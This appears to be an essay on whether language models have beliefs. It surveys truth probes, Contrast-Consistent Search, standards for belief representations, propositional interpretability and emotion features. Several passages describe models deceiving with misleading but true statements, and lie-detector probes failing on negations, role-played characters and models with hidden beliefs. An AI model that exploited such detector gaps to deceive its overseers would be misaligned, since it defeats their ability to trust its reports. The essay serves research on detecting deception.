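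Deception also doesn't require lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A detector that looked only for false statements would miss such cases.

### Truth probes

Most attempts at lie detection look for a mismatch between a model's output and what it internally treats as true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", from false ones, and described this as extracting a model's internal belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on Meta's LLaMA 30b, then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score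 about 50%.

| Layer the probe reads | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes in the last column were trained on the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies, but they still did little better than guessing. A probe whose output didn't change when "not" was added would score about 18% on the negated facts, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the originals. The probes in the middle column scored higher than that, but they clearly weren't tracking truth.

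Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, which needs no list of true and false statements. It trains a probe on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities the probe gives to the plain and the negated sentence, training makes this quantity small:

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

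The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes uncertainty. But a probe that gives 0.99 to every plain sentence and 0.01 to every negated one has a loss of only 0.0001, even though it is right only about half the time. The probes for the last and fourth-from-last layers did almost exactly this. In the fourth-from-last layer, the average was 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. Across training runs, accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%.

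Better training data can fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann thought a deeper one would remain. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth they are sure of. Among such sentences, truth almost always coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being commonly believed. Requiring consistency doesn't rule out all of these properties as what the probe detects. Accuracy isn't enough for belief either. Someone could forecast share prices accurately by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because he acts on his own predictions when he buys shares.

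Later work made progress on negation. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, however, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of their answers. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. One likely reason is that a probe can't tell these answers apart by recognising the character.

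The choice between realism and pragmatism affects how we should describe this failure. A probe that follows the conspiracy theorist's beliefs is a poor detector of falsehoods. But someone who takes the intentional stance might attribute those beliefs to the model while it plays the part, since they predict what it will say next. A realist would ask whether the model also has beliefs of its own that the role doesn't affect. "Truth" would be the wrong label for a direction that follows only the role's beliefs.

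In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to create models whose real beliefs researchers could check. He used 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs contradicted their statements, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. He compared four detectors, including two probes and a classifier based on the probabilities the models assigned to words. Among 31 other models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the probes and the classifier did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing scores 0.5), partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

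### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It is consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup.
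- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, as a belief, to decide what to output.

A researcher might test use by asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain, and changing its internal state so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. The other standards need their own tests. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), for example, tests coherence by putting affirmed or negated premises before a statement and checking how a probe's output changes.

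A state can meet each standard to different degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like. They consider both the state's role in the model and its usefulness to the people studying it. For example, they require true beliefs rather than reasonable ones partly because truth is easier to test. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and accept that better instruments could change what it takes to meet it.

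A realist will object that a model cannot acquire beliefs just because somebody built a better probe. Herrmann and Levinstein can reply that a model might already track truth in different ways for different subjects, and so have beliefs in some sense, without having one state that we could usefully label "belief". This seems right, and it separates two questions that a single label can confuse: whether the model uses the state as a belief, which is a fact about the model, and how much irregularity to tolerate before giving up the word, which is for us to choose.

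Some evidence already counts against uniformity. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction that best separates true from false statements about cities can change when the statements contain negations.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Having a belief takes more than representing a concept. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" might both be active in a system that represents *kill humans* or in one that represents *don't kill humans*. Representing a whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents that an earthquake has occurred might believe it, want it or only suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is the case. His long-term aim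 is a "thought log" that lists a system's most relevant attitudes over time.

Chalmers allows for looser counterparts of human attitudes. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Using these counterparts avoids some arguments about whether AI systems have minds. It also lowers the standard for ascribing attitudes, so a label such as "goal" in a thought log would not by itself show that a model wants anything in the way a person does.

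In the unfinished draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, the philosopher Anna Tsvetkov doubts that researchers have found propositions in networks. Probes can recover the state of an Othello board, but the network might store a square's location and colour separately, and the probe might combine them. Interventions don't settle this either, since changing one of several separate features could also change the output.

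The best evidence against her doubts comes from Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who studied sentences such as "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos" in 2024. They found that a model adds a tag to the activation for each name and place:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{Bob}} = \mathbf{f}_{\text{Bob}} + \mathbf{b}_1, \quad \mathbf{z}_{\text{Peru}} = \mathbf{f}_{\text{Peru}} + \mathbf{b}_1, \quad \mathbf{z}_{\text{Alice}} = \mathbf{f}_{\text{Alice}} + \mathbf{b}_2, \quad \mathbf{z}_{\text{Laos}} = \mathbf{f}_{\text{Laos}} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

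Each $\mathbf{f}$ stands for a person or place, and a shared tag $\mathbf{b}$ shows that two of them belong together. A probe can match the tags and output "Bob lives in Peru." Tsvetkov replies that giving two files the same folder label doesn't merge them into one file. Nothing in the tagged activations stands for *lives in*, and no single vector contains the whole proposition.

She is right that this isn't a sentence inside the network, but a content claim may not need one. If swapping the tags on Peru and Laos made the model answer that Bob lives in Laos, the tagged activations together would be doing something that could be correct or mistaken. The label would then apply to the whole pattern, not to the "Bob" or "Peru" feature.

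Tsvetkov also argues that even if networks encode propositions, researchers may not be able to tell which attitude a state belongs to. Directions overlap in superposition, and the supposed refusal direction now looks like one of many that contribute to refusals in different ways. A sparse autoencoder can separate "Bob" from "Peru", but it doesn't show whether the model has connected them. A thought log would also need a principled rule for what to leave out. A model that represents a queen as on one square might also count as representing that it isn't on any of the other 63, and the list of such consequences is endless.

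One could make the weaker claim that it is useful to treat networks as if they had propositional attitudes. Tsvetkov asks what this would add to a description in terms of tagged concepts. It might help us predict a good deal of the model's behavior. If we say the model takes Bob to live in Peru, we can predict its answers about his country, continent and likely language without tracing any tags. Dennett would consider that a good reason to say it. We would still need the tags to explain how the model produces those answers.

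### Emotion labels

Chatbots sometimes say that they are happy to help or sorry about a mistake (Anthropic, 2026). *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports finding "internal representations of emotion concepts" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Hybrid Horizons' commentary *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, these representations generalise across contexts and causally influence what the model says, what it prefers and how it behaves under pressure. The researchers call them "functional emotions" and do not present them as proof of inner experience.

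These emotion labels therefore ascribe more than covariation. Causal influence on what the model says and prefers is evidence for a use claim, provided that the effects depend on the link with the emotion. The phrase "representations of emotion concepts" expresses a content claim, but the content is the concept of an emotion, which a model can represent without having the emotion. "Functional emotions" goes further and compares the state's role in the model with the role an emotion plays in a person. By Dennett's standard, that comparison would be justified if it helped people predict what the model will do. A realist could accept that the state represents fear and still deny that it is fear.

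A feature labelled "fear" might be active because the user is afraid, because a character in a story is afraid, or because the model is about to write a reply that sounds frightened. If the label doesn't connect the concept of fear to a concept of who is afraid, a researcher can't use it to tell which of these activations, if any, is a mistake.
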